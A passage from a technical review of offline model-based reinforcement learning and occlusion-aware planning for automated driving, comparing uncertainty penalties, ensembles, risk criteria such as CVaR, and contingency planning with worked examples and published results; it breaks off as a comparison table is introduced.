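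On simulated robots, MOPO did best at tasks absent from the data. Trained on recordings of a robot running, it learned to jump and scored 4,017 points, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded run. Without the penalty, the average was 2,971 and scores varied far more. MOPO did worse on recordings from a single, partly trained policy, scoring 17.8 for a walking robot, compared with 81.3 for a method that stays close to the recorded behaviour. Yu and colleagues suspect that those recordings contain too few different actions to train a good model. Ordinary driving logs probably have the same weakness.

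### MOReL: stopping where the model is unreliable

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides combinations of situation and action into known and unknown. A combination is known if the model's prediction is guaranteed to be close to the truth. If the policy chooses an unknown combination, the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT and stays there, receiving a large penalty at every step. Nobody can check that guarantee directly, so in practice, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, the method marks a combination as unknown when the predictions of several learned models differ by more than a threshold.

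As with MOPO, the return in the pessimistic model is approximately a lower bound on the real one. With plenty of data, the learned policy falls short of the best policy by at most about

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T_U}\big]$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for a step and $T_U$ is the step at which the best policy first does something unknown. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 148 points if that happens after 30 steps and 1.3 points if it happens after 500. Since returns span only 200 points, the guarantee says little about a car that needs an unfamiliar manoeuvre within the next three seconds.

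The HALT state can also lead the planner to make the wrong choice in an emergency. With a penalty of 1 per step, the HALT state is worth about −99, while a crash that ends the drive carries a penalty of at most 1. A planner that can predict the crash would therefore choose it over an unknown swerve. If the logs contain no crashes, the crash is probably unknown too, and the planner has little reason to prefer the swerve.

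MOPO's gradual penalty is less drastic. Yu and colleagues point out that it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to situations the logs cover well, as a car might when steering around a badly parked van.

### A penalty in simulated traffic

Pande (2022), in *Driving by Dreaming*, tested a MOPO-style penalty on the NoCrash benchmark in CARLA. Five networks predicted the motion of the ego vehicle, while the other vehicles repeated their recorded motion during training. The penalty was proportional to the disagreement between the networks. Success rates in the test town were:

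| Training | Empty roads | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, no penalty | 99% | 96% |
| Five models, penalty weight 1 | 100% | 96% |
| Five models, penalty weight 5 | 98% | 93% |
| Five models, penalty weight 25 | 16% | 4% |
| One model, no penalty | 100% | 96% |

Neither the ensemble nor the penalty clearly helped. Another table in the thesis gives 91% instead of 96% for the planner without a penalty in dense traffic, so small differences mean little. The strongest penalty made the planner perform very badly even on empty roads.

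The penalty may have been unnecessary because of the data. Half of the 400,000 steps used to train the networks came from random steering and speed commands, which cover unusual actions far better than any log from a public road. The networks also modelled only the car's own response to its controls, which is regular and easy to learn, so their disagreement could not indicate uncertainty about what other drivers might do. On the harder Leaderboard routes, the planner without a penalty had a driving score of 28.6, while a policy trained by trial and error in the simulator scored 80.6. Pande thinks the replayed traffic may explain the gap.

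### UMBRELLA step by step

UMBRELLA, the planner by Diehl and colleagues, also models the other drivers. It builds on Henaff and colleagues' traffic model but searches for a new plan at every step instead of training a policy in advance. It uses three kinds of network: a traffic model that predicts the next scene and reward, a behaviour-cloned policy that proposes actions, and a value network that estimates the return beyond the planning horizon. It has two networks of each kind, trained on the same data from different starting weights.

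At every time step, the planner works as follows:

1. It draws a random latent code for the behaviour of the other drivers and keeps it fixed for the whole rollout, on the assumption that people do not change their driving style from moment to moment.
2. One of the cloned policies proposes an action. The planner adds random noise and blends the result with its previous plan.
3. The traffic model with the same number predicts the next scene. The predicted reward is the average over both traffic models.
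4. After 30 such steps, or three seconds on the highway data, the planner adds the value networks' average estimate for the next 30.
5. It repeats this for 300 rollouts on the highway, or 100 in CARLA, and averages their actions, giving more weight to rollouts with higher returns.
6. The car takes the first action of the averaged plan, and the process starts again.

For rollout $n$ with return $R_n$ and actions $a_{n,t}$, the averaged plan is

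$$a_t^*=\frac{\sum_n e^{\kappa R_n}\,a_{n,t}}{\sum_n e^{\kappa R_n}}$$

where $\kappa=0.5$ sets how strongly high returns dominate.

This weighting can make the planner less cautious, because each return depends on one sampled future. In the SPLT example, with its invented returns, keeping speed earns 10 if the neighbour stays in lane and −90 if it cuts in, easing off earns 8 or 6, and braking hard earns 3 either way. If the planner samples each combination once, keeping speed gets 64% of the weight, all of it from the future in which the neighbour stays. The rollout that crashes gets almost no weight, but it doesn't reduce the weight of the other rollout with the same action. If the three actions are accelerations of 0, −1 and −4 m/s², the weighted average is a braking rate of only 0.5 m/s². Comparing average returns would favour easing off, at 7, over keeping speed, at −40. UMBRELLA can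 brake harder once the neighbour starts to move over, but by then it has less room.

### The pessimistic variant

UMBRELLA-P adds up the returns of all the rollouts from each traffic model, discards the rollouts from the model with the higher total, and averages the rest as before. This makes it pessimistic about which model is right, but the averaging still gives more weight to lucky rollouts from the remaining model.

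It also differs from checking the worst case for each plan, as SPLT does. Suppose the two models predict these returns:

| Plan | Model A | Model B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 10 | −20 | −20 |
| Ease off | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Creep past | −30 | 5 | −30 |
| Total | −15 | −9 | |

UMBRELLA-P chooses model A because that model gives creeping past a low score. It then puts 92% of the weight on keeping speed, and model B's low score for that plan has no effect. A planner that compared the worst case of each plan would ease off.

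### UMBRELLA in tests

Diehl and colleagues tested the planners on Henaff and colleagues' highway data and on an unprotected left turn in CARLA. In the "shifted" CARLA setting, they changed the starting positions to create situations unlike those in training. MBOP is an earlier planner that, in this comparison, differs from UMBRELLA only in having no latent variable:

| Planner | Highway success | Highway reward | CARLA success, familiar | CARLA success, shifted |
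|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMBRELLA | 60% | 1.718 | 63% | 43% |
| UMBRELLA-P | 53% | 1.724 | 50% | 53% |
| MBOP | 50% | 1.669 | 27% | 20% |
| Behaviour cloning | 0% | 1.185 | 0% | 0% |
| Henaff and colleagues' policy | 70% | 1.781 | not tested | not tested |
| Human drivers | 100% | 1.463 | not tested | not tested |

The results support modelling several possible futures. In the familiar CARLA setting, UMBRELLA succeeded in 19 of 30 scenarios and MBOP in 8. MBOP's model has no latent variable, so it blends different futures into one prediction.

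The evidence that pessimism helps is much weaker. UMBRELLA-P succeeded in four fewer familiar scenarios than UMBRELLA and three more shifted ones, and differences that small often arise by chance. Diehl and colleagues suggest that in the shifted scenarios UMBRELLA-P relied on the model in which other drivers refuse to give way, so it waited for them. Its successful turns took about 0.4 seconds longer than UMBRELLA's, which fits this explanation.

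On the highway, UMBRELLA-P changed lanes less often, and cars hit it from behind more often. Those cars were repeating their recorded motion, so they could not brake. The test therefore penalised UMBRELLA-P for changing lanes less often, which might be harmless or even helpful in real traffic.

On the highway, planners could earn a high reward without driving safely. All the model-based planners earned more than the human drivers, but the humans never crashed and UMBRELLA crashed in 40% of drives. The reward has one part for keeping a distance from other cars and one for staying clear of lane markings. UMBRELLA's whole advantage came from the lane part, where it scored 0.902 against the humans' 0.642. Its distance score was almost the same as theirs (0.817 against 0.821).

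In CARLA, the reward includes a penalty for the moments before a collision, but all 1,200 training drives were free of collisions. The penalty was therefore zero in every example the models used to learn to predict rewards. Two of the three policies that produced the data often turned without reacting to cars from the side, and Diehl and colleagues removed the drives in which this led to a collision. The aggressive turns left in the data were the ones that happened to succeed, and some of that aggression also appeared in the learned planners. Adding models does not help here, because they all learn from the same filtered data.

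UMBRELLA's performance also depends heavily on its settings. On the highway, its success rate was 43% with one network of each kind, 60% with two and 43% with four, so the tests do not show that a larger ensemble helps. When the planner stopped blending each action with the previous plan, the success rate fell to 3%. Diehl and colleagues used test drives as well as the logs to search for the settings. Their implementation was too slow to run in real time.

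### Robust Imitative Planning

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, use an ensemble without predicting what other road users will do. In Robust Imitative Planning (RIP), each network $q_k$ estimates how likely an expert would be to drive a trajectory $y$ in the observed scene $x$. The planner looks for a trajectory that scores well and ends near the goal. Leaving out the goal term, the two main rules are

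$$\text{worst case:}\;\max_y\min_k\log q_k(y\mid x)\qquad\text{averaging:}\;\max_y\frac1K\sum_k\log q_k(y\mid x)$$

Suppose a car trained in a town without roundabouts reaches one, and three networks give these invented scores:

| Trajectory | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the island | −1 | −9 | −8 | −6 | −9 |
| Around the curve at normal speed | −2 | −2 | −5 | −3 | −5 |
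| Around the curve slowly | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

A planner with only the first network would drive across the island. Averaging selects the curve at normal speed. The worst-case rule selects the slow version, but only because no network scores it as implausible. If all the experts had taken bends fast, the worst-case rule would probably select a fast trajectory too.

Filos and colleagues trained the planners on a scripted driver in one CARLA town and tested them on road layouts that the town lacks:

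| Planner | Unusual turns (70 drives) | Hills (40) | Roundabouts (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| RIP, best case | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| RIP, averaging | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| RIP, worst case | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Across the three tasks, averaging and the worst-case rule each succeeded in 117 of 160 drives, compared with 90 for one network and 81 for the rule that relies on the most favourable network. The gain therefore came from requiring some agreement between networks, and these tests give no reason to prefer the worst case to the average. Averaging and the worst-case rule both still failed in most roundabout drives. On nuScenes, a dataset of real driving, the worst-case rule came closest to the recorded paths, with an average error of 3.29 metres in Boston against 3.64 for one network.

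The ensemble can also detect unfamiliar scenes. RIP measures the variance of the networks' scores for its chosen trajectory. In the example, this variance would be 2 for the normal-speed curve and 0 for the slow one. Filos and colleagues recorded the variance four seconds before each of 50 crashes and found that it gave a useful warning, while a single network's score did not. A variant called AdaRIP signals an expert to take over when the variance exceeds a threshold, then learns from the expert's driving. AdaRIP succeeded more often with more demonstrations, but it can forget earlier skills as it learns new ones.

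*Mimir* (2025), which presents another driving planner, objects that ensembles of this kind require training several models and make deployment much more expensive.

### The case against explicit pessimism

Before the planner drives, all these penalties and worst-case rules fix how it responds to uncertainty. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy can instead learn to adapt. Their method, NEUBAY, treats each model in an ensemble as one way the world might be, and trains a policy with memory to earn the highest average return across the models. Because the policy isn't told which model it is in, it learns to infer this from what happens.

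A choice between two slot machines illustrates the argument. In the data, machine 0 pays out half the time and machine 1 is never played. A sufficiently pessimistic policy plays machine 0 forever. Suppose machine 1 is equally likely to pay out 10% or 90% of the time. In 100 plays, a policy that tries machine 1 five times and then settles on the better machine wins about 48 times if machine 1's rate is 10% and about 90 times if it is 90%. It averages 69 wins, compared with 50 for the pessimistic policy.

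Training without penalties can again lead to overrated actions, which Ni and colleagues counter with long rollouts. An action's value is the sum of the predicted rewards during the rollout plus a learned estimate of everything after it, and this estimate is the part most prone to overrating. With $\gamma=0.99$, the estimate is multiplied by 0.95 after 5 steps but by only 0.08 after 256. NEUBAY uses 100 models and ends a rollout when their disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the data. Unlike MOReL, it does not penalize stopping there.

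On 33 simulated robot datasets, NEUBAY set new records on seven, but its average was below that of the best pessimistic method in all four groups of tasks. The type of data mattered more than the overall average:

| Data | Datasets where NEUBAY was among the best |
|---|---|
| Low quality | 5 of 11 |
| Medium quality, moderately varied | 5 of 7 |
| Medium quality, narrow | 3 of 15 |

Human driving logs are closest to the last row, since most drivers do much the same thing in a given situation. Penalties can still help with such data. Adding a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106 on one narrow dataset for a hopping robot, but a strong penalty lowered the average across that benchmark group's 12 tasks from 80 to 57. Ni and colleagues did not test driving, and they tuned two settings per dataset by running the policy in the true environment.

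The slot machines also differ from driving in that a losing play costs little and the game goes on, whereas a failed experiment at a crossing can injure someone. If an untried manoeuvre gains 5 points in 99 of 100 models and loses 100 points in the other, its average gain is 3.95 points, so a policy that maximises the average would try it. The argument for experimenting is stronger where a car can do so safely, for example by braking gently to learn how slippery the road is, or by signalling early to see whether a neighbouring driver makes room. A fixed penalty on unfamiliar behaviour could discourage such tests, even though they would make the rest of the drive safer.

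### When all the models agree and are wrong

Most of these methods use disagreement between models to detect where they are unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) successfully applies this idea outside driving, combining a MOPO-style penalty with a learned model to train policies for real robots. For roads shared by automated and human-driven cars, *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Physics-Informed World Model* (2026) uses disagreement to limit the influence of unreliable rollouts. Unlike UMBRELLA, it trains each network on a different resampling of the data, because disagreement would be useless as a measure if the networks converged to similar solutions.

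Disagreement can also fall as predictions get worse. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) describes an earlier finding that long rollouts in a common type of world model drift towards situations that the data cover well. The models agree there, so the measured uncertainty shrinks while the rollout moves further from what would really happen. If those situations have high rewards, the planner overestimates its return. In driving, a rollout of a risky merge might drift back to ordinary lane-following, and all the models would then predict a safe journey.

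The choice of units also affects how disagreement is measured. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) trains an ensemble of small networks for driving with a partly blocked view. Each network predicts the next observation from the recent history and the action. Because the inputs are not rescaled, quantities with large numerical values can dominate the disagreement. A disagreement of 5 m about a distant car's position could outweigh one of 1 m/s about a nearby cyclist's speed, even if the cyclist matters more.

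In that set-up, hidden road users appear in the observation as zeros. If a road user stays hidden in most of the training data, every network can learn to predict more zeros, and the ensemble's estimated uncertainty will be low. *Nothing to Disagree About* states the general limit that a model cannot distinguish what its inputs do not reveal from random noise, even if someone elsewhere could see it plainly. If the logs never showed a child stepping out from behind a parked van, the networks will all predict that the road stays empty, and neither a penalty on disagreement nor a worst-case choice between the models will slow the car.

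## Choosing a speed when a road user may be hidden

The ego vehicle's sensors cannot detect a child hidden behind a parked van, so a planner that responds only to detected road users drives as if the pavement were empty. To slow down in time, the planner needs to represent road users who might be hidden. It also needs a rule for how much delay to accept, given that usually no one is there.

### Unseen is not the same as empty

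Most planners receive a list of detected objects, which is the same whether the sensors have found a pavement empty or cannot see it. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by inserting hidden road users into recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and running each planner twice, once with the view blocked and once with the blocking vehicles made transparent.

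In 61 of the pedestrian tests, Ma and colleagues searched 1,316 manoeuvres and found none that would avoid a crash if begun after the pedestrian came into view. A simple planner based on the car-following formula IDM crashed in all of these tests with the view blocked, but in 7% with a clear view. The hand-written planner PDM-Closed crashed in 84% with the view blocked and 54% with a clear view. LatentDriver, a learned planner, crashed in 74% either way. Ma and colleagues suspect that its input, which covers 80 by 20 metres, sometimes omits a pedestrian the sensors can see.

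Such collisions also happen on real roads. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three involving driverless Waymo cars in 2023 and 2024. A city bus hid a car, a delivery truck hid a cyclist, and an SUV hid a vehicle turning left. Injuries were minor, and the reports do not assign blame.

A planner can represent hidden road users with a belief, a probability distribution over the possible true states given everything observed so far. For the van, the belief might be a 0.2% chance that a child is about to step out. After an action $a$ and a new observation $o$, the planner updates its belief $b$ with the transition probabilities $T$ and the emission function $E$:

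$$b'(s')\;\propto\;E(o\mid s')\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

The sum projects the belief forward in time, and $E$ gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. Seeing an empty pavement lowers the probability that a child is present, while seeing only the side of the van barely changes it.

Other drivers' behaviour is also evidence of whether a vehicle is hidden. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) starts from a 10% chance of a hidden vehicle and updates it from what visible vehicles do. Suppose a car ahead has priority at a junction, and drivers in that position brake 80% of the time when a vehicle is coming out of the side road and 10% of the time otherwise. Seeing the car brake raises the probability of a hidden vehicle to 47%, while seeing it continue without braking lowers the probability to 2.4%. The 10% starting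 value is partly a choice about driving style, because a higher value could make the autonomous vehicle overly cautious.

### The speed from which the car can stop

The safest simple rule is to drive no faster than the car can stop within the distance it can see to be clear. During a delay $t_d$ before the brakes act, the car travels $v t_d$. Braking at a constant rate $b$ then takes another $v^2/2b$. To stop within a clear distance $d$, the car needs

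$$v t_d+\frac{v^2}{2b}\le d\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad v\le -b\,t_d+\sqrt{b^2t_d^2+2bd}$$

With 8 metres of clear view, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the limit is $-3+\sqrt{105}\approx7.2$ m/s. Changing the conditions one at a time gives:

| Clear view | Delay | Braking | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 7.2 m/s |
| 4 m | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 4.5 m/s |
| 16 m | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 11.2 m/s |
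| 8 m | 1.0 s | 6 m/s² | 5.5 m/s |
| 8 m | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² (slippery road) | 5.6 m/s |

Driving slightly too fast has serious consequences. At 10 m/s, the car covers 5 of the 8 metres before the brakes act and is still moving at 8 m/s when it reaches the obstacle.

The formula applies to someone standing in the lane at the edge of the car's view. A pedestrian who steps out from the kerb may appear much closer, but she needs time to reach the car's path. If she moves at 2 m/s and the car passes 1 metre from the van, she needs half a second. If she appears very close to the car, its front passes her before she reaches its path, and if she appears far enough ahead, the car can stop. Between these distances is a stretch of length $v^2/2b$ in which the car can neither get past her in time nor stop. This stretch is 1.3 metres long at 4 m/s and 8.3 metres long at 10 m/s. If the car passes 2 metres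 from the van, she needs a full second, and the stretch disappears at any speed up to 6 m/s. The car can therefore slow down less if it passes farther from the van.

### Planning against everyone who could be there

A planner can avoid estimating probabilities by assuming that somebody is in every hidden place. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) calls these hypothetical road users phantoms. Phantom vehicles follow the lanes, perhaps above the speed limit, while phantom pedestrians can be anywhere. The planner computes their forward reachable set, which contains every state that they could reach within a given time:

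1. It marks every area that the sensors do not cover as possibly occupied. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) includes everything beyond the sensors' range.
2. For each future moment, it expands the marked area by the distance a phantom could travel. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) does this on a grid and rounds outwards, so that the set is never too small.
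3. It rejects any plan that could meet a phantom.
4. After the next observation, it removes the parts that the sensors now show to be empty.

Keeping track of earlier observations makes the set smaller. If the ego vehicle saw 20 metres of empty side road one second ago and a bus now blocks the view, a phantom limited to 15 m/s must still be at least 5 metres from the junction.

This approach guarantees safety only if its assumptions about speed, braking and sensing hold, and it makes trips slower. *Don't double it* (2026) warns that planning for the highest possible risk can cause deadlock in dense traffic and make the car unpredictable to others. Planning with a belief is less conservative, as *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) notes, but it has no safety guarantee and can be computed only with a simplified state.

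Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, instead limit the probability of a collision to $\epsilon$. From many simulated passes, they build a table of the chance $\Psi$ of passing safely from each position $p$ and speed $v$. When $\Psi$ falls below $1-\epsilon$, the controller chooses the acceleration $u$ closest to normal driving that satisfies

$$\frac{\partial\Psi}{\partial v}u+\frac{\partial\Psi}{\partial p}v\;\ge\;-0.2\,\big(\Psi-(1-\epsilon)\big)$$

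If $\Psi$ is 0.90 and the target is 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.01, so the chance of a safe pass must rise by at least one percentage point per second.

They tested the controller in the CARLA simulator, at a crossing where pedestrians walked out from behind a parked truck. Each cell gives the share of 50 trials without a collision and the travel time:

| Controller | Start 180 m away at 2 m/s | Start 120 m away at 6 m/s | Start 60 m away at 2 m/s |
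|---|---|---|---|
| Probability limit | 98%, 27 s | 98%, 24 s | 100%, 11 s |
| Brakes at any estimated risk | 100%, 55 s | 98%, 31 s | 98%, 23 s |
| Plans against phantom pedestrians | 94%, 38 s | 90%, 29 s | 82%, 28 s |
| Always stops at the crossing | 96%, 35 s | 96%, 29 s | 98%, 25 s |
| TransFuser (imitation) | 53%, 34 s | 70%, 19 s | 80%, 8 s |

The probability limit was much quicker than the other careful methods and about as safe. The phantom planner still had collisions because its model of the car's motion was inaccurate. However, the probability limit $\epsilon$ was 0.05 or 0.1, which permits a collision in one pass out of 20 or 10. A limit suitable for real streets would have to be thousands of times lower, and 50 trials could not verify it. The test also used the same pedestrian model that produced the table of safety probabilities.

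Ma and colleagues found a similar trade-off with Waymo recordings. With no pedestrian present, the IDM planner covered a median of 41 metres in four seconds. A version that drove more slowly everywhere covered 24 metres and crashed in 12% of the 61 tests. A version with virtual hidden hazards covered 17 metres and crashed in 24%. Adding virtual hazards is therefore not always better than lowering the speed everywhere. Some of the inserted pedestrians started moving only if the car's position and speed met a condition, so the slow planners may have avoided some encounters.

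### Mean, tail average and worst case

Once a planner has a belief about whether someone is hidden, it must decide how much weight to give an unlikely disaster. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance that a pedestrian is hidden behind a van. Driving fast earns 10 points if nobody is there and loses 1,000 if the car hits a pedestrian. Driving slowly earns 6 points if nobody is there and loses 50 if a pedestrian forces an emergency stop. Stopping before the van scores 0 in both cases.

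The mean return weights each outcome by its probability. The worst case is the lowest possible return. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between them and is the average return over the worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(Z)=\frac1\beta\int_0^\beta F_Z^{-1}(u)\,du$$

Here $Z$ is the uncertain return, which falls below $F_Z^{-1}(u)$ with probability $u$. For slow driving, the worst 5% of outcomes are the 0.2% with a pedestrian and another 4.8% without one, so the CVaR is $(0.2\times(-50)+4.8\times6)/5=3.76$.

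| Choice | Nobody there | Pedestrian there | Mean | CVaR at 5% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −1,000 | **7.98** | −30.40 | −1,000 |
| Slow | 6 | −50 | 5.89 | **3.76** | −50 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Driving fast is best by the mean, driving slowly by CVaR, and stopping by the worst case. With a penalty of just over 2,000 for hitting the pedestrian, driving slowly would also be best by the mean, so changing the reward weights can have the same effect as changing the criterion. CVaR favors driving slowly here at any level between about 2% and 47%, so the level does not have to be exactly right.

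The probability that a pedestrian is hidden matters more. A planner that uses the mean switches to slow driving once this probability exceeds 0.42%. With CVaR at 5%, it drives fast below 0.02% and stops above 0.54%. With the worst case, it stops at any probability above zero, which helps to explain why a planner such as SPLT can end up standing still. If its belief gives a hidden pedestrian zero probability, the planner drives fast under all three criteria. UMBRELLA-P's pessimism is different because it chooses between models rather than between outcomes.

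### Learning the low end of the return

An ordinary action value $Q(s,a)$ is a mean, so it cannot distinguish a steady 8 points from 10 points with a rare disaster. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of the return, $Z(s,a)$. The usual update for $Q$ becomes a statement about distributions,

$$Z(s,a)\overset{D}{=}r+\gamma Z(s',a')$$

where the $D$ means that both sides have the same distribution. A common method is quantile regression. The network outputs $N$ values $q_1,\dots,q_N$, each for a different quantile level $\tau$, and training minimises

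$$|\tau-\mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,|u|,\qquad u=\text{sampled return}-q$$

At $\tau=0.1$, the loss penalizes an estimate that is too high nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so training moves the estimate to the value that a tenth of returns fall below. In practice, $r+\gamma q_j(s',a')$ replaces the sampled return, so the estimate can be updated before the drive ends.

The planner can then maximise any of the three criteria. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) picks the driving action with the highest CVaR. It uses an ensemble to predict returns and to measure how reliable the learned policy is.

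In *Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in the Presence of Uncertainty*, Rezaee, Yadmellat and Chamorro (2021) use the lowest quantile, $q_1$, as an approximate lower bound on the return. They argue that a planner that maximises the mean return behaves well only if the designer has matched the penalties to probabilities that nobody knows in advance. In their example, a walker beside a cliff sometimes slips. Maximising the mean selects the safer path if the walker slips 10% of the time, but the path along the edge if the walker slips 1% of the time. Maximising the lower bound selects the safer path in both cases.

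The planner learned by trial and error in the SUMO traffic simulator, not from driving logs. Its inputs were its own speed, an image of the road, and two successive maps of free, occupied and hidden space. Once a second, it chose a target speed and a sideways position. The reward increased with speed up to the limit and decreased with strong acceleration and distance from the lane centre. A collision gave a reward of zero and ended the drive.

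One scenario was a pedestrian crossing with an obstruction at the corner. The other was a curved road with a barrier blocking the view, and in half of those drives a stationary vehicle stood somewhere on the road. Rezaee and colleagues modified two standard algorithms, SAC and DQN, and trained each version eight times for 500,000 steps. They also wrote three planners by hand. "Fixed" drives at the speed limit, "naive" brakes for visible objects, and "aware" assumes that the hidden area is occupied, keeps to a speed from which it can stop and moves away from the obstruction. The collision rates and average speeds were:

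| Planner | Crossing | Curved road |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, mean | 17.2%, 9.3 m/s | 37.6%, 9.9 m/s |
| SAC with quantiles, mean | 17.8%, 9.1 m/s | 26.1%, 8.4 m/s |
| SAC with quantiles, lower bound | 6.4%, 7.0 m/s | 3.7%, 4.2 m/s |
| DQN, mean | 24.3%, 8.1 m/s | 38.7%, 10.5 m/s |
| DQN with quantiles, mean | 16.7%, 7.5 m/s | 20.3%, 8.0 m/s |
| DQN with quantiles, lower bound | 10.1%, 5.7 m/s | 14.5%, 2.3 m/s |
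| Fixed | 45.3%, 9.5 m/s | 50.5%, 14.5 m/s |
| Naive | 27.3%, 8.3 m/s | 26.9%, 8.8 m/s |
| Aware | 4.0%, 6.0 m/s | 0%, 7.3 m/s |

Maximising the lower bound reduced collisions for both algorithms in both scenarios. At the crossing, SAC did not improve when it learned the distribution but still maximised its mean, so all of its improvement there came from maximising the lower bound. For DQN, learning the distribution accounted for about half of the improvement. SAC, with and without the lower bound, also learned to move left before the crossing, which let it see further around the obstruction.

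The hand-written "aware" planner was still the safest. On the curved road, it avoided every collision while driving 75% faster than the best lower-bound planner. A learned planner adds little when a formula describes the hazard this well. It is more likely to help in scenes with too many hidden areas to write rules for, which these tests did not include. A high average reward also did not mean that a planner was safe. At the crossing, the naive planner earned the most reward despite colliding in more than a quarter of drives.

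The lowest quantile can also miss the worst case when it is rare. With 50 quantiles, each covers 2% of outcomes, and the lowest usually represents the 1% level. In the choice above, fast driving fails only 0.2% of the time, so its lowest quantile would be 10 and the planner would drive fast. A CVaR computed from the same 50 values would not reflect the risk to the pedestrian either. To capture that risk, the network would need more than 250 quantiles and enough examples to fit the lowest one. Rezaee and colleagues' simulations avoided this problem because hazards were common in them, with the fixed planner colliding in about half of the drives.

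Two further versions show why a planner should take into account that the car will see more later. They evaluated each action as if the car would repeat it for the rest of the drive. At the crossing, one never moved, and the other drove at 9.8 m/s and collided 42% of the time.

### One first move, several continuations

Contingency planning makes the expected information part of the plan. The planner prepares a separate continuation for each thing that the car may soon discover, but all the continuations begin with the same move, because the car has to act before it knows which one applies. For a shared move $a_0$ and a continuation $a^j$ for each future $j$ with probability $p_j$, one version of the problem is

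$$\min_{a_0,a^1,\dots,a^m}\;c(a_0)+\sum_j p_j\,C_j(a_0,a^j)\quad\text{with }(a_0,a^j)\text{ free of collisions in future }j$$

where $c$ and $C_j$ are the costs of the shared move and of each continuation. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes work by Hardy and Campbell in 2013 that optimised several paths with a shared start in this way. It notes that most such planners still do not assess hidden areas explicitly.

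At the crossing, suppose that the pavement behind the van comes into view when the car is 8 metres away. Whether or not a child is there, the plan is to slow from 10 to 7.2 m/s by that point. If there is a child, the car can just stop in time. If the pavement is empty, it speeds up again. With gentle braking and acceleration of 2 m/s², the car has to start slowing about 12 metres before the pavement comes into view and loses roughly 0.4 seconds. Stopping and starting again at the same rates would lose 5 seconds. In the worked example, a rule that requires only a collision-free continuation would choose slow driving, since an emergency stop would be uncomfortable but would avoid a collision.

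Nyberg and colleagues use this kind of rule. Their planner optimises for the case in which visible road users move as predicted and no hidden ones emerge, but it accepts a plan only if a safe fallback exists against every road user who could be hidden. It builds a tree of possible speed profiles, discards branches without a fallback and keeps the best candidate in each speed range. If no branch remains, the car carries out the fallback from the previous cycle.

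Nyberg and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated road over a crest, where the view shrinks from 50 to 15 metres. The car started at 14 m/s with a target of 15 m/s, could brake at 5 m/s² and had a delay of 0.2 seconds, so the stopping formula gives a limit of about 11.3 m/s at the crest. Without a check for hidden vehicles, the planner could not stop in time for a stationary car on the far side. A safety check applied after the search stopped the car just in time, but it made the car brake hard even when the road was empty and then speed up until the check intervened again. With the check inside the search, the car slowed smoothly in advance and could still stop. The test covered one scenario in one lane with perfect perception, and no part of the planner was learned. They suggest learning the cost function, the choice of candidate speeds and a fast approximation of the safety check.

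It also matters when the continuations separate. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) points out that a plan that branches too early may commit the car before the uncertainty is resolved. If a second parked car delays the view until the ego vehicle is 4 metres away, a plan based on a clear view from 8 metres brings the vehicle to that point at 7.2 m/s, when only 4.5 m/s is safe.

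A car can also move in a way that lets it see hidden road users sooner. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) optimises two trajectories with a shared start, one that improves the view and one that provides a safe fallback. The tests used simulation and a robot one-tenth the size of a car.

### What logs can teach about people the car never saw

Logs contain some information about hidden road users. If a cyclist behind a bus becomes visible two seconds later, a developer can label the earlier frames as containing a hidden cyclist. *Planning with Occluded Traffic Agents using Bi-Level Variational Occlusion Models* (2022) learns a model of hidden road users and their likely movements from real recordings. *Scene Informer* (2023) predicts which hidden areas are occupied and how the road users in them may move. Some of the earlier work it builds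 on infers what is in hidden areas from the behaviour of visible drivers. On a quiet street, however, there may be no other driver whose behaviour would reveal a child behind a van.

Dangerous examples are extremely rare in driving logs. Ma and colleagues replayed 33,648 Waymo recordings, about 84 hours of driving, and found only three in which a hidden vehicle emerged and came into conflict with their reference car. Developers therefore add hidden road users artificially.

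Jia, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, place vehicles in hidden lanes of Waymo scenes and use a diffusion model to steer them towards a conflict. A network then learns to predict the risk $R_i$ at each point of the ego vehicle's path, and the planner adds $R_i v_i^2$ to its cost, so high speed costs most where the risk is high. They compared five ways of choosing a speed in 100 recorded scenes with hidden road users:

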